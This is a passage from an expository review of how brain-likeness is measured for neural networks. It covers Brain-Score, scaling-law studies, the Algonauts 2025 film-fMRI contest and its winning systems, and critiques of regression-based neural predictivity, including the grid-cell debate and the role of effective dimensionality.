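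The Brain-Score team introduced CORnet-S in 2019. The network has just four main blocks, one each for V1, V2, V4 and IT, while a typical classifier of the time had dozens of layers. It is recurrent: each block feeds its output back into itself and processes the image several times. When the team compared variants of the design, recurrence was the feature that best predicted both brain score and ImageNet accuracy. CORnet-S had the highest brain score of any network at the time. Schrimpf and colleagues called it the first success of model building guided by the benchmarks, but noted that it still fell short on some of them. This result is hardly independent evidence that the platform works, because the same group built both the network and the test.

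VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a better example of a brain comparison leading to a useful design change. They had noticed that networks whose activations matched V1 more closely were also harder to fool with adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to cause a mistake. So they replaced the first stage of standard networks with a fixed simulation of V1, made of edge filters with realistic settings and some random noise, and trained only the later stages. The resulting networks classified ordinary photographs about as well as before and resisted altered ones better, a benefit that the V1 score did not measure.

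Other researchers also reuse the submitted networks. Brain Encoding Response Generator (BERG), the simulation tool mentioned earlier, gives access to hundreds of them. A user chooses a network and a brain area, and BERG fits the regression once, in a few minutes, using the layer already assigned to that area. It then stores the weights and predicts how the recorded neurons would respond to any images the user supplies. A laboratory without monkeys can use these predictions to try out an experiment before asking another laboratory to run it. The documentation's example is vonegrcnn_47e, apparently a descendant of VOneNet.

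BERG fits its V1 and V2 regressions to responses to synthetic texture patches, and its V4 and IT regressions to the MajajHong2015 recordings. A user who wants predictions for colour photographs of street scenes has to assume that the regressions also hold for images quite unlike those used to fit them.

MIT Quest also lists recent papers that used the platform, including a 2026 study of how to reduce the power consumption of retinal prostheses. In another, from August 2026, Dujmović and colleagues argued that networks that do well on a Brain-Score benchmark of Gestalt perception, the grouping of parts into wholes, don't support human-like grouping. Their paper is part of a wider dispute, in which the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has been prominent, over which image features account for the scores. The critics could use the platform's own benchmark to make their case because it was publicly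 available.

### What scaling up improves

Neural networks tend to improve along a predictable curve, known as a scaling law, as they get larger and train on more data. Gokce and Schrimpf wanted to know whether brain scores follow such a curve too. Earlier comparisons had mostly used ready-made networks that differed in size, data and training method all at once, so nobody could tell which difference mattered.

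The two researchers trained networks from six families from scratch under controlled conditions. The families were the convolutional networks AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, along with vision transformers and CORnet-S. For some families they also varied the width or depth. The training images came from ImageNet or from EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million pictures chosen to reflect the objects people encounter. Some networks were trained on the full set and others on as little as one image per category. The researchers then tested each network on Brain-Score's benchmarks for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour.

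The results fit two curves, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³:

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

In each curve the first number is the level that the score approaches as training grows without limit. With these rounded coefficients, the curves give the following scores:

| Training operations | Neural score | Behavioural score |
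|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The first hundredfold increase in training adds about 0.05 to the neural score and the second adds about 0.02, while the behavioural score keeps rising. The behavioural score's eventual approach to 1 is an extrapolation, but Gokce and Schrimpf observed the neural score flattening in the networks they trained.

Adding training data helped more than enlarging the network. The fitted neural score levelled off at 0.44 when the researchers enlarged only the networks, and at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet when they enlarged only the training set. They estimate that ten times as much computing power is best used on about five times as much data and a network twice as large. The kind of image also mattered. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the curve, and training on handwritten digits barely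 changed the score.

When training images were scarce, CORnet-S matched the brain better than the other convolutional networks and the transformers did. ResNets and EfficientNets had fairly high neural scores even before any training. As the training sets grew, the model families converged. Gokce and Schrimpf took this to mean that features such as recurrence and convolution reduce the data a model needs, and that enough training eventually makes up for their absence. If so, CORnet-S, which topped the leaderboard in 2019, had a real advantage that shrinks with more training.

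### The 2026 study

All of this rested on two small sets of monkey recordings and one behavioural experiment. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf therefore repeated the exercise on eight datasets in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. Three came from electrodes in macaques, two from human fMRI, two from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and one from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The largest contained 70,000 images. The researchers fitted the curves to the 2024 networks and checked them on twelve held-out networks, which had up to 846 million weights. Some of the twelve had trained on as many as 2.2 billion images.

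The scores in the two studies are not comparable because the later one used a different regression and different noise ceilings, but the pattern was the same. On all eight datasets, alignment (the researchers' word for a ceiling-adjusted brain score) rose with pretraining, the initial training on images alone, and then levelled off. The twelve held-back networks followed the curves, although their training methods included matching images to captions and learning without labels. Vision transformers started well behind CORnet-S but overtook it at larger scales.

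The second part of the study tested whether brain data could move a network past this plateau. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf first fitted the regression that predicts the recordings from a network, and froze it. They then adjusted the network's weights to improve the predictions, alternating between batches of brain data and batches of ImageNet photographs so that the network could still recognise objects.

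This fine-tuning produced small gains. A small vision transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. A much larger transformer's average rose slightly more, from 0.539 to 0.547. ResNet-50 and the small ConvNeXt barely improved, and they got worse on some datasets. The most aggressive fine-tuning settings lowered the small transformer's average by 0.058.

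Two checks suggest that the networks had learned something about how brains respond to images. When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, fine-tuning lowered the scores. Fine-tuning on the correctly matched recordings also raised scores on other datasets. Under the settings the researchers chose, a network gained 0.011 on the dataset used for fine-tuning, 0.006 on others of the same recording type and 0.005 on those of a different type. Learning the quirks of one laboratory's electrodes would not have improved predictions of another laboratory's scans. The gains also grew with the amount of brain data and had not levelled off at the largest sizes available, except with one noisy EEG dataset, so larger recordings may make fine-tuning more worthwhile.

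Scores rose most when the mapping regression had more pairs of images and responses to learn from, with the network itself unchanged. They rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each doubling added a similar amount. The fitted curves approach a perfect score of 1 for the EEG and MEG recordings and one of the fMRI datasets. They level off at around 0.8 for the other fMRI dataset and above 0.9 for the largest electrode dataset.

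Changing the form of the mapping also helped. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf replaced the linear regression with a small attention module that learns which parts of the network's output to combine and shares most of its weights across subjects. The average score over six datasets rose from 0.516 to 0.527, with about a tenth as many fitted weights. The score rose from 0.801 to 0.846 on the largest electrode dataset but fell from 0.453 to 0.414 on MEG. The average gain is nearly twice the small transformer's gain from fine-tuning, although the two averages cover different datasets.

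These results make any leaderboard score harder to interpret. A network that explains half of the explainable variance in IT may be a poor model of IT, or the experimenter may have shown the animal too few pictures to fit the regression properly. The 2026 study indicates that too few pictures account for a good part of the gap. That is encouraging for researchers who want accurate predictions of brain activity, but less so for those who hoped the gap would show how to build a more brain-like network. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf caution that better prediction alone does not establish that a network works by the same mechanism as the brain.

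### How much came from the platform

The evidence on whether brain scores still rise with classification accuracy is mixed. In the 2026 study, the relationship was positive in all 84 brain areas and sensor groups, whether the networks had trained on ImageNet or EcoSet. In the older macaque recordings, the correlation among ImageNet-trained networks was 0.70 for V4 and 0.83 for IT. Among ImageNet networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy, the correlation with the average brain score was still 0.67. This doesn't contradict the 2018 paper, because 40 per cent is well below the 70 per cent at which the link weakened there. The slope does flatten among the most accurate networks. Ahlert and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues in which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match IT less well.

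Computer vision researchers probably deserve most of the credit for better networks, at least up to the plateau. They designed the architectures, collected the training images and found the training methods, and would have done so without Brain-Score. They also produced the networks that led the ranking in 2024. Training directly on brain data, the most obvious way to pursue a higher neural score, has so far added about a hundredth of a point or less on average. CORnet-S and VOneNet show that neuroscience can contribute useful designs, but CORnet-S's lead in matching the brain disappeared with larger training sets.

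The overall scores can't show how fast the field has moved, because an average over six benchmarks in 2020 and one over more than a hundred in 2026 measure different things. Researchers could use the platform to measure progress by running the old networks on the new benchmarks and comparing them with recent ones. They can't compare that progress with what would have happened without the platform.

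The platform's clearest contribution is to have revealed the plateau. Gokce and Schrimpf could compare hundreds of networks on the same tests because other people had already collected the recordings and standardised the tests. They then released their own networks and code, and the 2026 study started from those. Other groups are finding similar limits with their own data. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that many leading vision models, though quite different from one another, scored effectively the same when compared on fMRI recordings of people watching natural videos. In 2018 modellers could only suspect that a larger classifier was a poor use of their budget, but they now have good reason to think so.

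## The Algonauts prediction contests

The Algonauts Project has run a contest every two years since 2019. Each contest has a single dataset, a deadline and a winner, and the organizers withhold the brain responses to the test stimuli. Brain-Score, in contrast, accepts networks at any time and keeps adding benchmarks.

Algonauts and Brain-Score also reward different things. Brain-Score developers submit a network, and the platform uses a fixed procedure to map the network's activations to brain responses. Algonauts entrants submit only predicted brain responses, so they can use any network, train any part of it on the brain data and choose any mapping. The team with the best prediction system therefore wins, and its score is weak evidence that any off-the-shelf network inside the system resembles the brain.

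| Edition | Stimuli | Brain data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Photographs of objects | fMRI and MEG | Match between the network's and the brain's similarity tables (RSA) |
| 2021 | Three-second video clips | fMRI, ten people | Correlation at each voxel, adjusted for noise |
| 2023 | Photographs of everyday scenes | High-resolution fMRI, eight people | Squared correlation at each point on the cortex, adjusted for noise |
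| 2025 | Long films with sound and transcripts | fMRI, four people | Correlation in each of 1,000 brain areas, not adjusted for noise |

From 2021, the contests scored predicted brain responses instead of similarity tables, so a team could raise its score by improving the fitted mapping as well as by finding a better network. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 winners adjusted a vision transformer to the brain data.

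### The 2025 contest

The 2025 recordings came from the Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling (CNeuroMod) in Montreal, which scanned each participant for almost 80 hours while they watched television and films. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as the largest set of fMRI responses to films then available. Entrants could train on 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends* (seasons 1 to 6) and 10 hours drawn from *The Bourne Supremacy*, *The Wolf of Wall Street*, *Hidden Figures* and the BBC nature documentary *Life*. They also received the video, the soundtrack and a timed transcript. The scanner took a measurement every 1.49 seconds, and the organisers averaged the voxels within each of 1,000 brain areas, called parcels.

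For the in-distribution test, teams had six months to test their systems as often as they liked on season 7 of *Friends*. The organisers withheld the brain responses to that season. An out-of-distribution test decided the winner. It used two hours of material from six films, which the organisers revealed only in the final week, when each team could make at most ten submissions. The Algonauts Project (2025) offered €9,000 for first place, €5,000 for second and €3,000 for third.

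The score is a plain average of Pearson correlations over parcels *p*, films *m* and people *s*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\;\frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{6}\;\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{p=1}^{1000} r_{s,m,p}$$

The organisers weighted every parcel equally, including those that hardly respond to films, and did not divide by a noise ceiling. The scores are therefore much lower than Brain-Score's and not comparable with them. The organisers' baseline, a linear regression on visual, audio and language features, scored 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on the unseen films.

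### How the winning system works

A team from Meta AI finished first of 263 with a system that d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe in full. It starts with three publicly available networks, one each for text, sound and video, whose weights the team left unchanged. A prediction takes six steps:

1. The language model Llama-3.2-3B processes each word of the transcript together with the 1,024 words before it.
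2. The audio network Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0 processes the soundtrack in 60-second chunks.
3. The video network V-JEPA 2 processes 64 frames from the preceding four seconds. To save memory, the team averaged its activations over the whole picture, which discards information about where things are on the screen.
4. The system averages each network's activations within groups of layers, compresses them to 1,024 numbers for every half-second, and joins the three streams.
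5. A transformer with eight layers combines information across a window of about two and a half minutes.
6. A linear layer, with separate weights for each person, converts the result into predictions for the 1,000 parcels.

Only the weights in the last three steps are trained on brain data. During training, the team blanked out streams at random so that the system would still work when one was missing, as in a silent film.

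The team then trained 1,000 versions with different random starting points and settings, and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Within each parcel, a version with validation score *r* received a weight proportional to exp(*r*/0.3), so a version that scored 0.30 counted only 1.4 times as much as one that scored 0.20. Since the weights did little to single out the best versions, most of the benefit must have come from averaging many of them. Averaging helps because errors that differ between versions partly cancel, as noise does across repeated recordings.

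d'Ascoli and colleagues also compared the system with a noise ceiling, which they estimated from two films that each participant had watched twice. The average ratio was 0.54, and predictions in auditory and language areas came close to the ceiling. They describe this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance, but it is a ratio of correlations. Squaring it gives about 29 per cent.

### What decided the ranking

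*Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) reproduces the final leaderboard and compares the leading systems. Scotti and Tripathy were on the team from the Medical AI Research Center (MedARC), which placed fourth.

| Rank | Team | Main way of combining information over time | Score | Distance from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta AI (TRIBE) | Transformer | 0.2146 | |
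| 2 | NCG, Max Planck (VIBE) | Transformer | 0.2096 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | SDA, Max Planck | Recurrent network | 0.2094 | 0.0052 |
| 4 | MedARC | Convolution, with no non-linear steps | 0.2085 | 0.0060 |
| 5 | CVIU-UARK, Arkansas | No published report | 0.2055 | 0.0091 |
| 6 | University of Chicago | Transformer that also used earlier brain states | 0.1987 | 0.0159 |

TRIBE's lead over second place was slightly larger than the gap between second and fifth. TRIBE had the highest score for three of the four people, but SDA did better on the fourth. Second and third place differed by 0.0002, so their order may be luck. Ying and colleagues later retrained one system 15 times and concluded that differences below 0.00077 were too small to separate two methods.

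Scotti and Tripathy found that every top team with a published report used pretrained networks and combined vision, sound and language. No top team trained a feature extractor from scratch, even with 65 hours of recordings per person. They also concluded that the architecture hardly mattered and that ensembling decided the winner.

Single-model scores suggest that ensembling affected the rankings. A single TRIBE model scores 0.196 on the unseen films, which would have put it below sixth place. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single MedARC model with default settings scored 0.203. That model had 3.5 million trainable weights and trained in less than two minutes. MedARC's official entry averaged the best five models for each parcel. Averaging the best 20 gave 0.2117, enough for second place, but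 the team finished the calculation too late to submit it. The VIBE team also had a late ensemble, which scored 0.2125 and would have cut TRIBE's lead to about 0.002.

One qualification to the claim about architecture is that a successful system evidently needed some way to combine information over time, although a convolution, which is a simple weighted sum, did about as well as a transformer. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed TRIBE's transformer, its validation score fell from 0.31 to 0.23. When Torrico Villanueva and colleagues removed their convolution, their score on season 6 of *Friends* fell from 0.304 to 0.200. Combining information over time helps partly because the blood signal is slow. But the best convolution covered 67 seconds, much longer than that signal's usual delay, so information from earlier in the film probably helped too.

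Some systems also used information that the viewers didn't have. VIBE's transformer could draw on later moments of the film, which slightly improved its predictions. SDA's recurrent network processed the film in both directions, and TRIBE's audio features contained information from up to a minute ahead. The contest allowed this, and it makes sense if the aim is accurate prediction, but a model of how the brain follows a film as it unfolds couldn't use information from later in the film.

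### From *Friends* to unfamiliar films

TRIBE's score fell by a third between the two tests, from 0.3195 to 0.2146, and varied widely among the six films.

| Test material | Kind | TRIBE's score |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | Familiar sitcom | 0.320 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | Live-action feature | 0.260 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | Animated feature | 0.245 |
| *Passe-partout* | Quebec children's programme | 0.232 |
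| *World of Tomorrow* | Cartoon | 0.192 |
| *Planet Earth* | Nature documentary | 0.189 |
| A Charlie Chaplin film | Silent, black and white | 0.169 |

Gifford and colleagues hoped such a breakdown would reveal what encoding models fail to capture. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues found a similar weakness on *Life*, which they note has no human characters or storyline. Their system predicted responses to it worse than responses to the dramas, especially in visual and frontoparietal areas. The systems may have learned to predict responses to people and conversation better than responses to moving scenes in general. But without a noise ceiling for each film, the low scores could also mean that viewers responded less consistently to some films than to others.

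The Chaplin film shows how teams could use leaderboard scores to select predictions. The film has no dialogue, so the MedARC team first gave its language model a dummy transcript containing only time stamps. In another submission it used a model without language features that was also trained without *Life*, and the average score on the film rose from 0.175 to 0.180. The contest server returned a separate score for each film and person, so the team could pick the best prediction for each from its submissions. The combined entry would have scored 0.2105 instead of 0.2085. The rules permitted this, but Torrico Villanueva and colleagues acknowledge that it partly defeats the purpose of finding one model that generalises.

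### After the contest

The organisers then opened a permanent leaderboard on the same test data, with unlimited submissions. *MIRAGE* (Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, May 2026) reported a single model that scored 0.217 on the unseen films, slightly above TRIBE's thousand-model ensemble. Averaging the predictions of 15 MIRAGE models raised the score to 0.227. TRIBE joins the outputs of three separate networks, while MIRAGE uses Qwen3-Omni, one network that processes video, sound and text together. MIRAGE keeps Qwen3-Omni's weights fixed and learns which of its 48 layers to draw on.

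Ying and colleagues went a step further in October by adjusting Qwen3-Omni to the brain data. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps each original weight matrix *W* and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here *B* and *A* are thin matrices that contain far fewer numbers than *W*. The corrections and a linear readout together had 61 million trainable weights. The method, called BrainLoRA, raised the score on the unseen films from 0.187 to 0.222, and a more flexible readout raised it to 0.228. Retraining all 20 billion weights with that readout gave 0.225, so training the extra weights didn't help.

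| System | *Friends*, season 7 | Unseen films | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.20 | 0.09 | 55% |
| TRIBE, one model | 0.303 | 0.196 | 35% |
| TRIBE, 1,000 models | 0.320 | 0.215 | 33% |
| MIRAGE, one model | 0.310 | 0.217 | 30% |
| MIRAGE, 15 models | 0.323 | 0.227 | 30% |
| BrainLoRA, one model | 0.327 | 0.228 | 30% |
| BrainLoRA, 261 models | 0.343 | 0.248 | 28% |

Noisier recordings of the unseen films could explain part of the fall. But every system was tested on the same recordings, so noise can hardly explain why the baseline lost 55 per cent of its score and the best system only 28 per cent. The newer systems generalise better to unfamiliar films. Ensembling still improves scores almost as much as a new method does. It added 0.010 to MIRAGE's score and 0.020 to BrainLoRA's. Nearly all of BrainLoRA's gain came from its best 15 models, which scored 0.247 without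 the other 246.

The 261-model ensemble led the leaderboard when Ying and colleagues wrote their paper, but on 10 November 2026 the leader among 27 entries was a system described in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). It scored 0.2551, and the next two entries were 0.0018 and 0.0038 behind. The system mixes predictions from many multimodal networks and refines them in nine stages. The last stage uses 24 mixing coefficients, one for each combination of person and film, which Zhang and colleagues chose with the help of the 24 test scores that the server returned. They acknowledge that this makes the result adaptive rather than an untouched test of generalisation.

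This is overfitting the test, and its effect could easily be as large as the lead. The MedARC team had gained 0.002 by choosing predictions based on returned scores, slightly more than the gap between first and second place in November. Zhang and colleagues have cleaner evidence for part of their method from a separate test on four films with public recordings. There, they gave different networks different weights in different brain regions. This scored higher than equal weights for every combination of person and film, and each person's average gain was between 0.006 and 0.011. They did not compare their grouping of regions with any other.

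### Which gains concern the brain

The result most likely to be a finding about the brain is that combining modalities improves predictions in association cortex, which receives input from several senses. d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE with some of its input streams removed. It scored 0.22 with text alone, 0.24 with sound and 0.25 with video. The best pair, text and video, reached 0.30, and all three together reached 0.31. For the first participant, the full system beat the best single-stream version by up to 30 per cent in association areas such as the prefrontal cortex, but did worse than the video-only version in primary visual cortex. If the gain came only from more inputs and weights, it should have appeared in primary visual cortex too.

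This does not yet show that those areas integrate the senses. Each parcel averages many voxels. If some respond to speech and others to faces, a system with both streams will predict the average better, even if no neuron combines the two. Maps of which stream matters most in each area have a similar limitation. TRIBE, MIRAGE and BrainLoRA all assign visual areas to video and auditory areas to sound. That agreement is reassuring about the systems, but neuroscientists already knew which areas process sight and sound.

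In MIRAGE, with the same transformer on top, features from Qwen3-Omni scored 0.195 on the unseen films and features from three separate networks scored 0.174. Gokce and colleagues conclude that what a network learns by processing the senses together is relevant to the brain. Fused features also outperformed unfused ones when both came from Qwen-Omni networks. However, only the fused features had passed through a large language module, and this extra processing may account for some of the difference.

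People's responses also have much in common. MedARC's system scored 0.304 on season 6 of *Friends* with a separate output layer for each person, and 0.273 when all four shared one. Ying and colleagues trained their corrections on three people and fitted only a new readout for the fourth, whose predictions gained 97 per cent of the usual improvement. Without further training, the corrections also helped to predict recordings from another laboratory with different viewers, films and scanner, so they must reflect something general about how people respond to films.

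BrainLoRA's linear version gained 19 per cent on the unseen films, compared with about 1 per cent for the small vision transformer that Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf fine-tuned on brain data. The comparison is rough, because the stimuli, recordings and scores all differ, and the earlier network also had to keep recognising objects.

Ensembling and choosing predictions by returned scores are engineering techniques. Averaging a thousand models may give the best forecast of a scan without offering a hypothesis about how the brain works. Gifford and colleagues accept that prediction is not explanation, but argue that it still helps because researchers can use a ranking to find which properties make models successful, and can try out experiments on simulated responses. d'Ascoli and colleagues go further, suggesting that interpretations deserve the most trust when they come from the model that predicts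 best, and that TRIBE's first place therefore gives their approach scientific credit. The 2025 results don't support this further claim, because TRIBE owed its first place to ensembling and its analysis of the senses would be just as informative if it had come fourth.

The fitted part of these systems also accounts for a large share of the scores. Gokce and colleagues compared MIRAGE with a plain linear regression from the same Qwen3-Omni features. On the unseen films, the regression scored 0.134 and MIRAGE scored 0.217.

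## When the regression earns the score

Brain-Score uses a much simpler mapping than the Algonauts systems do, but it too can make a network look more like the brain than it is. The regression can amplify a faint pattern of activity in a layer and cancel the rest.

### What a linear mapping can do

Suppose that a site in IT responds to the size of an object and to nothing else. A network has two units. One outputs ten times the picture's brightness plus the object's size, and the other outputs ten times the brightness alone. Size and brightness vary independently across pictures, and by the same amount. The unit that includes size has a correlation of only 0.10 with the site, and the brightness unit has none. But a regression can give them weights of 1 and −1:

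$$(10 \times \text{brightness} + \text{size}) - (10 \times \text{brightness}) = \text{size}$$

The prediction is perfect, even for new pictures, although brightness accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variance in the network's activity.

The regression also has more to work with when a network's activity varies in many independent directions. Suppose pictures differ in 100 independent features, a site responds to a fixed mixture of them, and a network covers some randomly chosen directions in this space. With enough pictures and no noise, the share of the site's variance that the regression captures equals, on average, the share of directions the network covers. The correlation is roughly the square root of that share.

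| Independent directions in the network | Share of the site's variance predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 25 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.95 |

The 90-direction network predicts well because it covers nearly everything that varies in the pictures, although nobody designed it to match the brain. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't expose this, because the fit carries over to them. Brain-Score's limit of 25 weighted sums helps somewhat, because the regression can't use all of a network's directions at once. But the regression chooses those sums by comparing the activations with the recordings, and it has more to choose from when a network has more directions.

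The mapping between model and brain has to be somewhat flexible. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) explains that individual animals differ, so pairing each model unit with one neuron is likely to fail when researchers apply one model to several animals. But flexibility lowers specificity, making it harder to distinguish the brain's mechanism from alternatives.

Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, raise the same concern about fitting thousands of units to each neuron, and they checked their own model for it. Their network learns each stage separately and without labels. It predicted V1, V2 and V4 better than an object-recognition network of the same architecture. It kept its lead when the regression used fewer units, which makes the lead harder to attribute to the regression.

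### The Goodhart argument and the grid cells

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) object to the whole method in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*. They argue that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a good model of the brain. Instead, the field "simply asserted a proxy", neural predictivity, and then overfitted to it. If researchers pick networks by how well a linear regression can predict brain activity from them, they will find networks that suit linear regression, and the results will reveal general properties of regression and little about the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law. A companion version, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, describes the method as overused and asks for a more pluralistic approach.

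Schaeffer and colleagues use the word "overfit", but they mostly object that the field has the wrong test. There is some evidence against overfitting in the narrower sense, where the ranking of networks would depend on one set of electrodes. When the Brain-Score team introduced CORnet-S, it checked whether networks kept their order on other IT recordings. Scores correlated 0.87 with those from new monkeys that saw the same images, and 0.57 with those from a very different set of photographs. A correlation of 0.57 allows a good deal of reordering, but it still suggests that the ranking isn't specific to the original recordings. These checks don't address Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection, because a bias that comes from regression would affect old and new recordings alike.

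Their main example comes from navigation. Each grid cell in the medial entorhinal cortex fires whenever an animal reaches one of many regularly spaced places that form a triangular lattice. The cells are grouped into modules that each have their own spacing, which grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. A single module can't give an unambiguous position over a large area because its pattern repeats, but several modules together can.

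Several prominent papers had reported that grid cells emerge when a recurrent network learns path integration, which means tracking its position from its own velocity. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grid cells, even though a single grid-like unit was enough for a network to count as a possible success.

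Whether grid cells emerged depended on the form of the output that the researchers trained the networks to produce. Grid cells emerged when the target outputs had a central peak surrounded by a dip, but not when they were plain coordinates. The targets with the peak and dip stood for place cells, which fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no such dip. Even with these targets, almost all the networks learned only one module of grid cells, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers chose for the peak. When the researchers made the targets more varied, as real place cells are, the networks still tracked their position but no longer developed grid cells.

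Yet in 2021 Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks of this kind explained nearly 100 per cent of the variance in mouse recordings that recordings from other mice could explain. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete could not examine the analysis because its code was not public, so they offered a conjecture about the result. They trained the same five architectures, measured how many independent directions the activity of each had, and found that architectures with more directions had higher published scores. They cautioned that this was not yet strong evidence.

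Sorscher, Nayebi, Yamins and others published a reply defending the link between path integration and grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the reply's new code produced grid cells from simpler targets only with unstated settings, such as switching off half the units at random during training. The problem for neural predictivity remains whichever side is right about the origin of grid cells, because networks with only one module predicted the recordings about as well as another mouse did.

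This failure is striking, but it concerns one brain area and one set of recordings. The medial entorhinal cortex also contains many cells that are not grid cells, so a score that summarises all the cells can be high even if a model gets the grid cells wrong. The example shows that a model can score near the ceiling while lacking a fundamental property, but it can't show how often that happens in the ventral stream.

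### Units, directions and alignment

If the regression is responsible for high scores, networks that give it more features to fit should score higher. The Brain-Score team ran a simple test of this in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* by comparing each network's neural scores with the number of features in its highest-scoring layer. For V4, layers with more than 1,000 features scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.46. For IT, the team found no significant correlation.

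This is good evidence that layers don't score highest simply because they are large. It is weaker evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because Brain-Score compresses every layer to 1,000 components before fitting. The number of units is also a poor guide to the number of independent directions, since a layer of 100,000 units that all rise and fall together has only one.

Effective dimensionality is a better measure. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a layer's activity along its principal components, then

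$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three components with equal variance give an effective dimensionality of 3. If their variances are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.04, because nearly all the activity lies along one direction.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) used 10,000 photographs to calculate the effective dimensionality of 568 layers, mostly from ResNets. They also tested how well each layer predicted the responses of the 168 IT sites to held-out images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted these responses better, even after allowing for depth and the number of weights. The same was true of human fMRI recordings.

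Their simulations suggest that networks with more directions will tend to predict better, as in the table above, when all the networks overlap with the brain to some extent but differ widely in dimensionality. Dimensionality should have little effect on the score if the networks differ mainly in how well their strongest directions line up with the brain's.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite this result to support their argument, but Elmoznino and Bonner interpret it differently and also found that high-dimensional networks were better at learning new categories of images. A visual system might therefore benefit from many dimensions, in which case the networks that score well would share a real property with the brain. Both interpretations predict a correlation between dimensionality and score, so the correlation can't show which is right.

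Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separated the two influences mathematically. They wrote the prediction error after fitting on *p* images as a sum over the network's directions:

$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(p)$$

Here *W*ᵢ is the alignment, the share of the brain responses' variance that lies along direction *i*. *E*ᵢ(*p*) is the fraction of that share that the regression fails to predict, and it depends on the variances of the network's activity and on the number of images. The regression needs fewer images to learn directions with large variance than those with small variance.

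As an invented example, suppose that two networks have the same effective dimensionality, and that for each one the regression misses 10 per cent of the brain's variance along the network's strong directions and 90 per cent along its weak ones. If 80 per cent of the brain's variance lies along the first network's strong directions, the error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If only 20 per cent lies along the second network's strong directions, the error is 0.74. The first network has the lower error because it is much better aligned with the brain.

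Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 networks, and its predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. They then combined the variances of a trained ResNet-50 with the alignment of an untrained one, and vice versa. For IT, the trained network's alignment gave a low error with either set of variances. Training had improved the predictions because it aligned the network's directions more closely with those of the recordings. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that high scores reflect only the general properties of regression.

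Canatar and colleagues also found that effective dimensionality was not well correlated with prediction error in their data. Their result may conflict with Elmoznino and Bonner's because the two studies took their measurements differently. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each feature over the whole image before measuring dimensionality, and found a weaker relationship when they did not. Canatar and colleagues kept every position separate. They also mixed convolutional networks with transformers, and Elmoznino and Bonner warn that dimensionality is comparable only between similar architectures.

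Other results from the same analysis give reason for caution about the ranking. Layers with similar errors often differed in whether the error was concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as the standard version, but its errors had a different pattern. The theory also implies that the order of networks can change with the number of images used for fitting, because weak directions contribute only when there are enough images.

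### Scoring candidates against a known network

Good alignment with the recordings still doesn't establish that a network shares the brain's design. Nobody knows that design well enough to check, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew. If the scoring method works, the candidate with the same architecture as that network should score highest.

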